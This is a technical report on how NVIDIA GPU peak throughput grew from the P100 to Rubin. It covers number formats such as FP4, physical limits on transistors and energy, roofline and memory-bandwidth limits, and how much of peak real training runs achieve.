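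Rated power per billion transistors fell from about 20 watts on the P100 to about 5 watts on the B200. That drop alone would have allowed four times as many transistors within the P100's 300 watts. The B200 has 13.6 times as many transistors as the P100, and NVIDIA made up the difference by raising the rated power 3.3-fold.

Dally attributes much less of the gain to transistors. He describes a thousandfold gain in inference from the K20X, a 2012 NVIDIA chip with a peak of 3.94 teraFLOPS in FP32, to the H100, with 4,000 in sparse FP8. He attributes a factor of only 2.5 to the manufacturing process. In a talk in Singapore, published as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he extended the comparison to Blackwell, for a gain of 5,000. He attributed a factor of 32 to number formats, 3 to the process, and 2 each to sparsity and the second die, which leaves about 13 for complex instructions.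 The table compares both breakdowns with one calculated from the chips above, ending with Rubin's sparse FP4 peak of 50,000 teraFLOPS.

| Source of the gain | Dally, 2012 chip to H100 | Dally, 2012 chip to Blackwell | P100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | 8.8 |
| Matrix and other complex instructions | 12.5 | 13 | 4.3 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 11 (transistors per die) |
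| Second die | – | 2 | 2 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Other gains per transistor | – | – | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,360 |

The largest disagreement, over the manufacturing process, is mostly a matter of definition. Dally notes that the spacing of the metal wires on the chip shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, although the names "28 nanometres" and "4 nanometres" suggest a factor of seven. He measures the process by performance per watt, so his threefold gain is close to the fourfold fall in power per transistor between the P100 and the B200. However, neither of his lists includes the increase in the chips' total power, and the second die accounts for only part of that increase. Some of the gain that he credits to better design probably came from the chips using more electricity.

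His figure for complex instructions is easier to check. Dally puts the cost of fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting the numbers at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), with all figures converted to an older 45-nanometre process. A single 16-bit multiply-add then costs only 1.5 picojoules, so the chip spends twenty times as much energy on preparation as on arithmetic. The V100's matrix instruction performs 128 operations for 110 picojoules with the same preparation cost:

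single multiply-add: (30 + 1.5) ÷ 2 ≈ 15.8 picojoules per operation

matrix instruction: (30 + 110) ÷ 128 ≈ 1.1 picojoules per operation

The saving is about 14-fold, close to Dally's figure of 12.5. Peak throughput per transistor rose by less, probably because instructions account for only part of a chip's area and power.

For number formats, Dally argues that the energy and chip area needed for a multiplication grow with the square of the number of bits. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the work to a quarter. His slides support this fairly well: a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes 3.4 times the energy and 4.7 times the area of a 16-bit one. Shorter formats save less on addition, though, and the energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its length. This helps explain why halving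 the format has usually doubled peak throughput instead of quadrupling it. Dally describes gains of four, four and almost four for the three halvings from 32 to 4 bits, which multiply to nearly 64, but he gives the total as 32.

These attributions depend on one another, because the area saved by the short formats adds throughput only on chips that use it for more arithmetic units. None of the three columns shows a large contribution from clock speed, which rose only modestly over the decade. All three include several gains that chip makers cannot repeat at the same size.

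### What the B300 and Rubin give up

The B300 shows how far NVIDIA will cut some peaks to raise another, because it has the same 208 billion transistors as the B200 and uses the same manufacturing process. NVIDIA's totals for boards of eight GPUs give the following dense peaks per GPU, in trillions of operations per second:

| Format | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 37 | 1.25 | 33 |
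| FP32, general cores | 75 | 75 | 130 |
| INT8 (8-bit whole numbers) | 4,500 | about 190 | 250 |
| FP16 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| FP4 | 9,000 | 13,500 | 35,000 |

From the B200 to the B300, NVIDIA raised the dense FP4 peak by half but cut the FP64 peak by a factor of 30 and the INT8 peak by a factor of 24. The higher FP4 peak explains the roughly threefold gap between FP8 and FP4 noted earlier. The sparse FP4 peak stayed at 20,000 teraFLOPS, according to NVIDIA's description of Blackwell Ultra.

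Rubin's FP8 peak is 4.4 times its FP16 peak, so its Total Processing Performance is 64,000 if calculated from FP16 and 140,000 if calculated from FP8 or FP4. Over the two years from the B200 to Rubin, dense FP16 grew by 33 per cent a year, while dense FP8 and FP4 grew by 97 per cent a year. Rubin's peak for 8-bit integers is only one seventieth of its FP8 peak. The rule that halving the number of bits doubles the speed described NVIDIA's chips up to the B200, but it no longer predicts the peaks of the newest ones.

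The Rubin specification also has two FP4 figures, 50,000 teraFLOPS for inference and 35,000 for training. NVIDIA's footnotes define the inference figure as sparse and the training figure as dense. A table in the company's technical description of the Vera Rubin platform lists FP4 inference peaks of 10,000 teraFLOPS for Blackwell and 50,000 for Rubin, a fivefold difference, but it compares a dense figure for Blackwell with a sparse one for Rubin. The gain is 3.5-fold if both figures are dense and 2.5-fold if both are sparse.

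The inference figure may be more useful than older sparse peaks, because Rubin can create the zeros while a model is running, without the preparation that earlier chips required. NVIDIA's account of the Rubin architecture describes how this works in attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the others. The chip computes all the attention scores, then keeps two of every four neighbouring scores, records their positions, and discards the rest. This halves how many numbers the chip has to process in the next two steps, which turn the scores into weights and multiply the weights by another matrix.

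According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), NVIDIA said that most models can use the new feature without changes or further training, and showed benchmark scores close to those from dense arithmetic. NVIDIA also showed an image as an example, but it was a single selected case. This evidence, all from the manufacturer, supports using the 50,000 figure as a possible upper bound for inference, but not for training.

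Rubin's entries for scientific work depart even further from the formula of units times operations times clock speed. NVIDIA lists 33 teraFLOPS for ordinary FP64 arithmetic and 200 for FP64 matrix multiplication. The chip reaches the higher figure through emulation, in which software splits each long number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces on low-precision tensor cores and combines the results. The higher figure therefore measures how fast this algorithm runs on the tensor cores, and readers can infer little from it about how many FP64 units the chip contains.

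NVIDIA has also announced Rubin HPC, a separate chip for scientists. Deutscher (2026), in *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries*, reports that NVIDIA plans to ship it in 2028 with more than 50,000 general cores, compared with about 28,000 on Rubin. If it ships as planned, peak throughput on general cores could jump without matching progress for AI. A growth rate fitted to those cores would then reflect NVIDIA's decision to serve a different market.

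### Limits on transistors

How far transistors can shrink was the subject of a model that Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2022. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and predicts FP32 peaks without tensor cores. From 21 plausible features, such as memory size and clock speed, they kept two, the number of cores and the process size in nanometres. The fitted equation is:

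log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

Doubling the cores multiplies the predicted peak by about 1.9, and halving the process size multiplies it by about 1.3.

The two researchers then extended the past trends in both features until each reached a limit. They drew the limit for process size from a distribution with most of its weight below 3 nanometres and a minimum of about 0.7 nanometres, slightly more than the diameter of a silicon atom. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each one. The model also limits this, based on past designs. The lowest number of transistors per core was about 600,000 among all GPUs and about 2.4 million among those used for machine learning.

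Across 1,000 runs of the calculation with different draws, the median case had transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and progress end in 2033. In most runs, progress ended between 2027 and 2035, with a ceiling of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (100 to 1,000 teraFLOPS).

NVIDIA's chips have already passed the lower end of that range. The RTX 5090 reached 105 teraFLOPS in 2025, and Rubin reaches 130. For Rubin's 28,672 cores and 3-nanometre process, the equation gives about 94 teraFLOPS. That is 28 per cent too low, at least partly because the equation has no term for clock speed. The upper end of the range is still almost eight times Rubin's peak.

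Growth towards the ceiling has nevertheless been slower than assumed in the model, where the FP32 peak of the best GPUs doubles every 2.7 years. From the H100 to Rubin, the peak rose from 67 to 130 teraFLOPS in four years, a doubling time of 4.2 years. Rubin needed two dies to reach that figure, and each provides 65 teraFLOPS, slightly less than the H100's single die.

This is not early evidence of the physical limit, because the number of transistors per die more than doubled over the same period and NVIDIA used the extra ones for other things. The H100 has 4.7 million transistors per general core and Rubin has 11.7 million, whereas in the model, designers eventually reduce this ratio. The predicted ceiling therefore applies to a kind of arithmetic that NVIDIA no longer tries to maximise. It does not directly limit tensor cores, whose FP16 peak on Rubin is already four times the top of the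 predicted range.

Process size is also a weak measure of how small transistors are. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledged that it "seems to be a made-up term", but kept it because it had closely followed the smallest dimension of real transistors. Dally's comparison of wire spacing suggests that it no longer does, or at least that wires have shrunk more slowly than the process names imply. If so, manufacturers may reach the end of the naming scheme before transistors reach the size of an atom, and each step until then may bring smaller gains.

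Other estimates in the same study point to a slowdown at about the same time. A 2022 industry roadmap expected the basic dimensions of chips to stop shrinking around 2028. A more optimistic 2021 analysis estimated that transistor density could increase another 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers could stack circuits in layers. The Epoch AI model leaves out stacking and assumes that future GPUs will stay about the same size, so its result is best understood as a limit for a single flat chip of the current kind.

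### Limits on energy, power and silicon

Even if transistors can become much denser, a chip has to stay within its power budget. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the maximum number of operations per joule that the current kind of transistor technology could reach. They added up the minimum energy needed to switch transistors, to charge the wires between them and to supply the current that leaks through transistors when they are off. Their central estimate was about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time.

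A factor of 200 is 7.6 doublings. Peak dense FP16 throughput per watt rose from 0.42 teraFLOPS on the V100 to 2.25 on the B200, doubling every 2.9 years. At that pace, chips would reach the estimated limit about 22 years after 2023. This is rough, because the limit assumes that engineers remove almost every avoidable loss, and the last doublings would probably be much harder than the first. Still, energy limits appear to leave room for growth after the mid-2030s if chip makers can find ways to use it.

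Designing a chip to draw more power can raise its peak throughput sooner, but it does much less for the total computing capacity available to AI developers. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply can run only half as many chips if each draws twice the power. Rubin's gains come from both efficiency and higher power draw, and a growth rate for "the best GPU" combines the two. Someone estimating the computing capacity of a 100-megawatt site needs only the efficiency gain.

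The second die has a similar effect. Doubling the silicon in a package doubles its peak throughput without increasing the throughput a manufacturer can get from each wafer. Sharing a package does let the two dies exchange data quickly, at 10 terabytes per second on Blackwell Ultra. Dally said of the change that "we kind of cheated a little bit", and reduced his gain of 5,000 to 2,500 for a fair comparison. NVIDIA could join more dies, but each would add cost, power use and heat.

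Complex instructions have the least room for further gains. Dally puts the energy overhead of fetching instructions and numbers at about 11 per cent on current GPUs. Removing it entirely would allow only about 12 per cent more arithmetic for the same energy. Engineers could gain more by reducing data movement. In Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit uses about 5 picojoules, compared with 50 from memory spread across the chip and 640 from a separate memory chip. Better data placement would let a program use more of the GPU's peak throughput, but would not necessarily raise that peak.

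Sparsity could in theory still provide some gains. Dally and a colleague found a decade ago that they could remove most of the connections in a neural network without losing accuracy. But hardware needs extra circuitry to find and skip the resulting zeros when they are in irregular positions, so NVIDIA's chips require a fixed pattern. Dally lists patterns with more zeros as a future direction. The present pattern can double peak throughput in theory, but the gain has already fallen to a factor of 1.43 on Rubin because NVIDIA increased the dense FP4 peak by more than the sparse one.

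### How short the numbers can get

Shorter number formats contributed the most in both of Dally's breakdowns. The highest throughput figure on NVIDIA's specification sheets is now for FP4, but a developer benefits from it only if the model still works at that precision.

An FP4 number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, positive or negative. A value of 5 has to become 4 or 6, an error of 20 per cent. On its own, the format would be of little use for a layer whose weights range from thousandths to tens. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, stores a separate 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers and another scale factor for the whole matrix. If the largest of 16 weights is 0.03, the chip can use a factor of 0.005, so that it stores that weight as 6 and the smallest non-zero weight it can store is 0.0025.

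If the scale factor is large enough to cover the largest number in a block, most of the sixteen four-bit codes may fall where there are few values. A smaller factor reduces the largest values to the maximum the codes can represent, but represents the others more finely. Dally reports that choosing this cut-off well gives four bits nearly the accuracy that otherwise requires six.

The evidence suggests that inference in FP4 loses little accuracy. Tirumala and Wong (2024), of NVIDIA, tested two of the company's language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in BF16 and after conversion to FP4. The 15-billion-parameter model scored 64.2 per cent in BF16 and 64.5 per cent in FP4, and the 340-billion-parameter model scored 81.1 per cent in both. In its account of Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA reports that NVFP4 usually loses less than about one per cent of accuracy relative to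 FP8. These results come from the company that sells the chips, and a multiple-choice test may not reveal errors that accumulate when a model writes a long answer.

Training is harder because it makes many small changes to the weights. If each result is always rounded to the nearest available value, a small change can disappear every time. One remedy is to round up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so that the errors average out over many steps.

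In 2025 NVIDIA researchers used this and several other techniques to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in NVFP4. It scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test, compared with 62.62 per cent for a model trained in FP8. The NVFP4 model's prediction error stayed within about 1 per cent of the FP8 model's for most of the run, and the gap widened to about 1.5 per cent near the end. NVIDIA later announced that it was using NVFP4 to train the two larger models in its Nemotron 3 family. FP4 training has therefore moved beyond small experiments, at least at NVIDIA, which has the strongest reason to make it work.

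The 2025 run did not use FP4 throughout, however. The researchers kept some of the most sensitive layers in BF16, and this limits the gain in speed. Suppose that 15 per cent of a training run's arithmetic stays in 16-bit formats and the rest moves to FP4. On a B200, FP4 is four times as fast, so the run takes

0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.36

of the original time, a speed-up of 2.8 instead of 4. On Rubin, where dense FP4 is 8.75 times as fast as FP16, the speed-up is about 4. The slow layers take up a larger share of the time as the fast ones improve, so a developer gets less and less from further increases in the FP4 peak alone.

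The next halving would leave two bits, or four possible values. The scale factors would also take up a larger share of the data. With an 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number, and a two-bit version would use 2.5. The data would shrink by a factor of 1.8 rather than 2, and the next step, to one bit, would shrink it by 1.7. Larger blocks would reduce this overhead, but each factor would have to cover a wider spread of values.

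The arithmetic circuits would also gain less from further halvings of precision. A matrix multiplication adds up long series of products, and the running total needs many more bits than the inputs. Tensor cores have added the products of 16-bit numbers in 32-bit precision since the V100. Shortening the inputs shrinks the multipliers but leaves most of the adding circuitry in place, so the adders make up a larger share of the circuitry with each halving.

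Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that gains from shorter formats can continue. Dally is more optimistic. He said in his Singapore talk that chips could go "quite a bit less than four bits", and pointed out that compression methods can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. Compression mainly helps with storing and moving data, since a chip still has to turn the compressed symbols into numbers before it can multiply them. Asked whether the next ten years could match the last ten, Dally expected "a bunch of doublings" but conceded that whatever follows FP4 would be harder than the move from FP32 to FP16.

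## How much of the peak matrix tests and training runs reach

Even one large matrix multiplication usually falls short of a chip's peak throughput, because some arithmetic units wait for data or the chip lowers its clock speed. A training run on thousands of chips loses more time to communication, waiting and repairs. Published results from 2022 to 2026 range from about a fifth to two thirds of peak, but much of that spread arises because a chip has more than one peak figure and the results don't all use the same one.

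### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple way to find the highest speed a program could reach on a given processor:

attainable FLOP/s = the lower of peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. (Williams and colleagues preferred "operational intensity", because other researchers had used the older term for traffic between the processor and its cache.) On a graph of speed against intensity, the bandwidth limit is a sloping line and the peak is a flat one, so together they look like a roof. They meet at the break-even point, which for the H100 in FP16 is:

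989 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes/s ≈ 295 operations per byte

A program below 295 is memory-bound, and faster arithmetic would not help it. A program above 295 is compute-bound.

The layer from the earlier example, with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, needs about 4.3 billion operations to process 512 examples. In FP16, its inputs, weights and outputs occupy 13.6 million bytes. If each number moves to or from memory once, the intensity is 315 operations per byte, just above the break-even point. The arithmetic takes at least 4.3 microseconds, and the memory traffic takes at least 4.1.

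With a single example, the layer needs only 8.4 million operations, but the chip must still read 8.4 million bytes of weights. The intensity drops to about 1 and the attainable speed to 3.35 teraFLOPS, a third of one per cent of the peak. Reading the weights takes 2.5 microseconds even for one example, so processing 512 takes only 1.7 times as long. Developers who train models can send thousands of tokens through a layer together, which usually keeps the large matrix multiplications compute-bound, but a service that answers individual users often cannot process that many at once.

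The intensity also depends on how well the program uses the chip's caches. A program that fetched both 16-bit inputs from main memory for every multiply-add would perform two operations per four bytes, which would limit the H100 to 1.7 teraFLOPS. Programs avoid this by computing the output in square blocks. For each step of a 128×128 block, the chip reads 128 numbers from each matrix and performs 16,384 multiply-adds, or 64 operations per byte. The intensity is half the block's width, so reaching 295 this way would take a block about 590 numbers wide. That is too large for one streaming multiprocessor (SM), but SMs working on neighbouring blocks can share numbers through the chip's common cache.

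Steps that process each number separately have no such remedy. Replacing negative values with zero takes one operation for every two bytes read and two written, so the H100 can do it at no more than 0.84 teraFLOPS. Engineers therefore try to fuse these steps with a neighbouring matrix multiplication, so that the numbers stay on the chip between the two operations.

Williams and colleagues also compared two AMD processors. The second had slightly more than four times the peak of the first but the same memory bandwidth, so the break-even point rose from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte, and a program with an intensity below 1 gained nothing. NVIDIA made a milder change of this kind with the B300, which has a higher FP4 peak than the B200 but no more bandwidth.

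### Memory bandwidth against arithmetic

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic in both main data sets, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the memory size and bandwidth of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while FP16 throughput doubled every 1.4 years. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that bandwidth doubled about every 4.1 years and FP32 throughput every 2.3 years.

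The break-even point grows at the difference between the two rates. With Del Sozzo's FP16 figures, its doubling time is

1 ÷ (1/1.43 − 1/3.4) ≈ 2.5 years

and with Epoch AI's figures it is about 5.2 years. At either rate, a program with a fixed intensity would sooner or later become memory-bound. The break-even points of individual chips tell a less regular story, however. The last column below counts operations per stored number instead of per byte and ignores scale factors.

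| Chip and format | Dense peak (teraFLOPS) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Break-even, per byte | Break-even, per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100, FP16 | 21.2 | 0.7 | 30 | 61 |
| V100, FP16 | 125 | 0.9 | 139 | 278 |
| A100, FP16 | 312 | 1.6 | 195 | 390 |
| H100, FP16 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 591 |
| B200, FP16 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 | 563 |
| B200, FP4 | 9,000 | 8 | 1,125 | 563 |
| B300, FP4 | 13,500 | 8 | 1,688 | 844 |
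| Rubin, FP16 | 4,000 | 22 | 182 | 364 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 35,000 | 22 | 1,591 | 795 |

The largest jump came with the first tensor cores in 2017. The FP16 break-even point has fallen since the H100, because bandwidth rose 6.6-fold from the H100 to Rubin while the FP16 peak rose only 4.0-fold. The H200 lowered it to 206 with the same arithmetic units. If Rubin's bandwidth is 19.2 terabytes per second, the lower of NVIDIA's two figures, the last two break-even points per byte are 208 and 1,823. Dongarra and colleagues list only the H200 for the Hopper generation, so in their table the bytes available per FP16 operation still shrink with every generation.

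The break-even point is much higher in FP4, but each number takes up a quarter of the space it does in FP16, so a matrix multiplication performs about four times as many operations per byte. To break even, Rubin in FP4 has to use each number only about a third more times than the H100 does in FP16. So for large matrix multiplications, the memory wall has risen much less since 2022 than the fitted doubling times suggest. It remains a serious limit for steps that use each number only once or twice, and for steps that developers have to keep in 16 or 32 bits.

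Larger batches also raise the intensity, so the chips run closer to their peak. But a model learns from the average error over a batch, and beyond a critical size, adding examples barely reduces the number of steps it needs. The extra arithmetic then contributes little to training.

### Measured speeds on single chips

The roofline gives an upper bound on throughput, and tests show how close real programs come to it. The table compares several measurements, in teraFLOPS, with the dense peak for the same format.

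| Chip | Test | Format | Measured | Peak | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Equation solver | FP64 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 85% |
| A100 | Equation solver | FP64 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 87% |
| A100 | Matrix multiplication | FP16 | 258 | 312 | 83% |
| H200 | Equation solver | FP64 | 42.6 | 67 | 64% |
| B200 | Linpack | FP64 | 34.5 | 40 | 86% |

The FP64 results come from Dongarra and colleagues, who describe the B200 figure as preliminary. Both FP64 tests solve large systems of equations, mostly through matrix multiplication. The H200 reaches the lowest share of its peak. It also has the most FP64 throughput relative to its memory bandwidth, at 14 operations per byte compared with 5 to 10 on the other three chips. Memory-bound parts of the solver may therefore explain its low share, but four chips and two different tests are too few to be sure.

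AI formats on the newest chips seem to do worse. Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026), in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, timed matrix multiplications on three Blackwell GPUs and reached at least half of the datasheet peak in most formats. In FP4 on a B300 they reached about half. Their headline result allows a rough check. They imitate one FP64 multiplication with 59 multiplications in FP4, and on the B300 this is up to 83 times as fast as the chip's own FP64 arithmetic, which has a peak of 1.25 teraFLOPS. The tensor cores must then be doing about

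83 × 1.25 × 59 ≈ 6,100 teraFLOPS

of FP4 arithmetic, or 45 per cent of the 13,500 peak, even with the time for splitting and recombining the numbers included.

Part of the shortfall comes from the shape of the matrices. The H100 has 132 SMs, and if each works on one block of the output at a time, 133 equal blocks take twice as long as 132. Programmers can choose dimensions that divide evenly, but many don't know they need to. *The Million Dollar Matrix Multiply* lists matrix size among the causes of large drops in efficiency, along with data alignment in memory, the version of the math library and power throttling.

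### Power limits and the values in the matrices

Throttling, in which a chip lowers its clock to stay within its power limit, matters most for the programs that use the arithmetic units best, because these draw the most power. Dongarra and colleagues ran Linpack on the B200 in two configurations:

| Configuration | Speed (teraFLOPS) | Teraflops per kilowatt | Implied power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
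| Fastest | 34.5 | 41.7 | 827 |
| Most efficient | 23.1 | 51.4 | 449 |

The efficient configuration used 46 per cent less power and ran 33 per cent slower. Slower clocks allow a lower voltage, and the energy of switching a transistor rises with the square of the voltage. An operator with a fixed electricity supply could therefore get up to 23 per cent more FP64 arithmetic by buying more GPUs and running each below its top speed.

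Memory-bound work responds differently to a power limit. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports tests of a language model on Blackwell cards with limits from 300 to 600 watts. For a single request, the cards produced about 48 tokens per second at every limit from 400 watts up, because the arithmetic units were mostly waiting for memory. At 300 watts, the speed dropped by a factor of 3.1, and the energy per token rose to 2.5 times its value at 400 watts.

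The numbers inside the matrices also affect the speed. *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!*, a 2024 blog post by the engineer Horace He, reports 258 teraFLOPS, or 83 per cent of peak, for multiplying two 8,192×8,192 matrices with NVIDIA's standard library. A rival library's own test program reported 288 teraFLOPS for the same size. He traced the difference to the rival program's test matrices, which were filled with more regular numbers.

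A transistor uses energy mainly when it switches between 0 and 1. Regular numbers cause fewer switches from one operation to the next, so the chip stays under its power limit and can hold a higher clock speed. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse confirmed the first step of this explanation in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*. They kept the matrix sizes fixed and found that power consumption changed notably when they varied the distribution, similarity and placement of the values.

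*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects on the B300. Very large matrix multiplications pushed the chip into its power limit and lowered the clock, and their timing depended on the values being multiplied. A benchmark that uses zeros or small whole numbers can therefore overstate the speed developers will get with real weights. A 10 per cent difference between two libraries or chips means little unless both tests used similar data.

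### Model FLOP utilisation

For a whole training run, the usual measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU):

MFU = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s)

The numerator is the arithmetic that the model requires. The factor of six comes from two operations per weight per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The formula excludes extra arithmetic that a developer adds for convenience, so it measures progress through the training data rather than how busy the chips are.

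In 2026 NVIDIA reported training the language model DeepSeek-V3 on its GB300 system at 6,338 tokens per second per GPU. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026), it has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and the smaller number belongs in the formula. For one GPU and one second:

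6 × 37 billion × 6,338 ≈ 1,407 teraFLOPS

NVIDIA describes using 8-bit arithmetic for the attention and output layers, so the dense FP8 peak is the natural denominator for MFU. That peak works out at 5,000 teraFLOPS per GPU from NVIDIA's GB300 specification page, which gives an MFU of 28 per cent. NVIDIA's figure for the same run is 1,648 teraFLOPS per GPU, or 33 per cent of that peak. It is probably higher because it includes attention arithmetic that an estimate based on the number of weights leaves out.

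Older results are usually percentages of the 16-bit peak. Google reported 46 per cent for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model it trained in 2022 on 6,144 of its own TPU v4 chips. In 2024, Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on up to 16,384 H100s. Both results fall within the 20 to 70 per cent range that Epoch AI quoted for machine-learning training in 2023. Common supercomputing programs reached only 5 to 20 per cent.

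The table puts these beside two results from 2026, using both denominators where the chip has both formats.

| Run | Chip | Teraflops per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 2022 | TPU v4 | – | 46% | – |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | H100 | 380–430 | 38–43% | 19–22% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2026, before tuning | GB300 | 1,298 | 52% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2026, after tuning | GB300 | 1,648 | 66% | 33% |
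| Olmo-core test, 2026 | B300 | 858 | 38% | 19% |

PaLM and Llama 3 trained in 16-bit arithmetic, so the first percentage is the meaningful one for them. The second is more meaningful for the 2026 runs, because they used 8-bit formats for much of their arithmetic. Measured this way, utilisation has fallen since PaLM, although the speed per chip is several times higher.

The last row comes from Tao and colleagues, who trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs. Their chips have almost the same peaks as the ones NVIDIA used, but delivered about half the throughput. The two models differ, and NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks have faster connections than the eight-GPU machines Tao and colleagues used. NVIDIA's engineers also spent three months tuning their own model, which raised its speed by 27 per cent on the same hardware. A forecaster who assumes that every B300 will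 reach 33 per cent of its FP8 peak is assuming that everyone can match NVIDIA's results.

### Where the time goes

Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange data. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different examples, and the groups then average the changes they computed. In expert parallelism, chips hold different sub-networks and send tokens to one another. The roofline model also applies to these connections. An H100 can perform about 1,100 FP16 operations in the time it takes to move one byte over NVLink. NVIDIA's specification page for the Vera Rubin rack lists 0.45 terabytes per second of network bandwidth per GPU for traffic outside the rack. At peak, each GPU can perform 78,000 FP4 operations in the time it takes to move one byte over that network.

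Developers try to hide this delay by moving data for one batch while computing another. NVIDIA reports that it overlapped nearly all of the communication between experts in DeepSeek-V3 and gained 8 per cent. But Tao and colleagues found that communication could slow the computation beside it by more than the time the overlap saved, because both compete for the same chip's resources.

A second loss comes from dividing the layers among chips in a pipeline. The first chip passes its results to the second and starts on the next small batch, but the last chip has nothing to do until the first batch arrives. With equal stages, the idle share of the time is

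(stages − 1) ÷ (batches + stages − 1)

so eight stages and 32 batches leave each chip idle for 18 per cent of the time. Unequal stages make it worse, because every chip waits for the slowest. NVIDIA gained 4 per cent on DeepSeek-V3 by rearranging the layers until the imbalance was below 1 per cent.

The CPU that issues instructions to the GPUs can also slow them down. In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of tokens each expert processes varies, and older software sent these counts to the CPU and waited for a response. NVIDIA moved this step onto the GPU and fused many small operations. Together, the changes made DeepSeek-V3 more than 8 per cent faster and the much smaller gpt-oss-20B 93 per cent faster. The delays between operations probably slow small models more because each operation finishes so quickly that the delays take up most of the time.

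Mixture-of-experts models also require work that the formula for MFU leaves out, because its six operations per weight cover only the active weights. When Tao and colleagues added experts without changing the arithmetic per token, the throughput of their early system fell. The chips still had to store all the weights, exchange updates to them and apply those updates, and this work grows with the total number of parameters.

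A shortage of memory can force developers to do some arithmetic twice. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and the chips may not have enough memory to store them all, so developers discard some and compute them again. In a controlled comparison, Tao and colleagues found that recomputing every block cut peak memory use by about a quarter and throughput by about a fifth. Their figure of 858 teraFLOPS excludes the repeated arithmetic, so the MFU of 19 per cent understates how busy the chips were.

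Training runs also lose time to failures, which most MFU figures leave out because they describe a run while it is working. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. After each interruption, the software has to reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the steps since then. Meta still kept the system productive for over 90 per cent of the time. An MFU of 41 per cent during normal running would then be about 37 per cent over the whole period. Newer systems may need time to become as reliable. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) identifies unreliability as a problem of the GB200, and singles out downtime of the backplane, which connects the GPUs in a rack.

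### Why shorter formats lower utilisation

Moving to a shorter format speeds up the matrix multiplications but not everything else. Suppose that a training step takes one second in FP16, half of it for matrix multiplication at full speed and half for other work. The MFU is 50 per cent. If each halving of the format doubles the peak and leaves the other half-second alone, the results are:

| Format | Matrix time (s) | Other time (s) | Speed-up | MFU against that format's peak |
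|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0× | 50% |
| FP8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.33× | 33% |
| FP4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1.6× | 20% |

The developer finishes sooner at each step, though the MFU drops by more than half. In practice, shorter numbers also reduce memory traffic and communication, so the speed-up is somewhat larger than in this example.

NVIDIA's results from November 2025 fit the pattern. The company trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in NVFP4 and got 42 per cent more performance per Blackwell GPU than in the previous round of the same benchmark, partly because of other software improvements. If the earlier run used FP8, the peak throughput used to calculate MFU doubled while training speed rose by only 42 per cent, so MFU fell by 29 per cent.

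A forecast is safest if it uses the same number format throughout. Multiplying a chip's FP4 peak by the 40 per cent that Meta achieved in 16-bit arithmetic gives far more training compute than the chip can deliver.

### Speed-ups in MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training measures how fast a system trains a range of models to a target accuracy (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). This measure does not require choosing a denominator. Suppliers can use any format that still reaches the target, so a shorter format improves the result only to the extent that it saves time.

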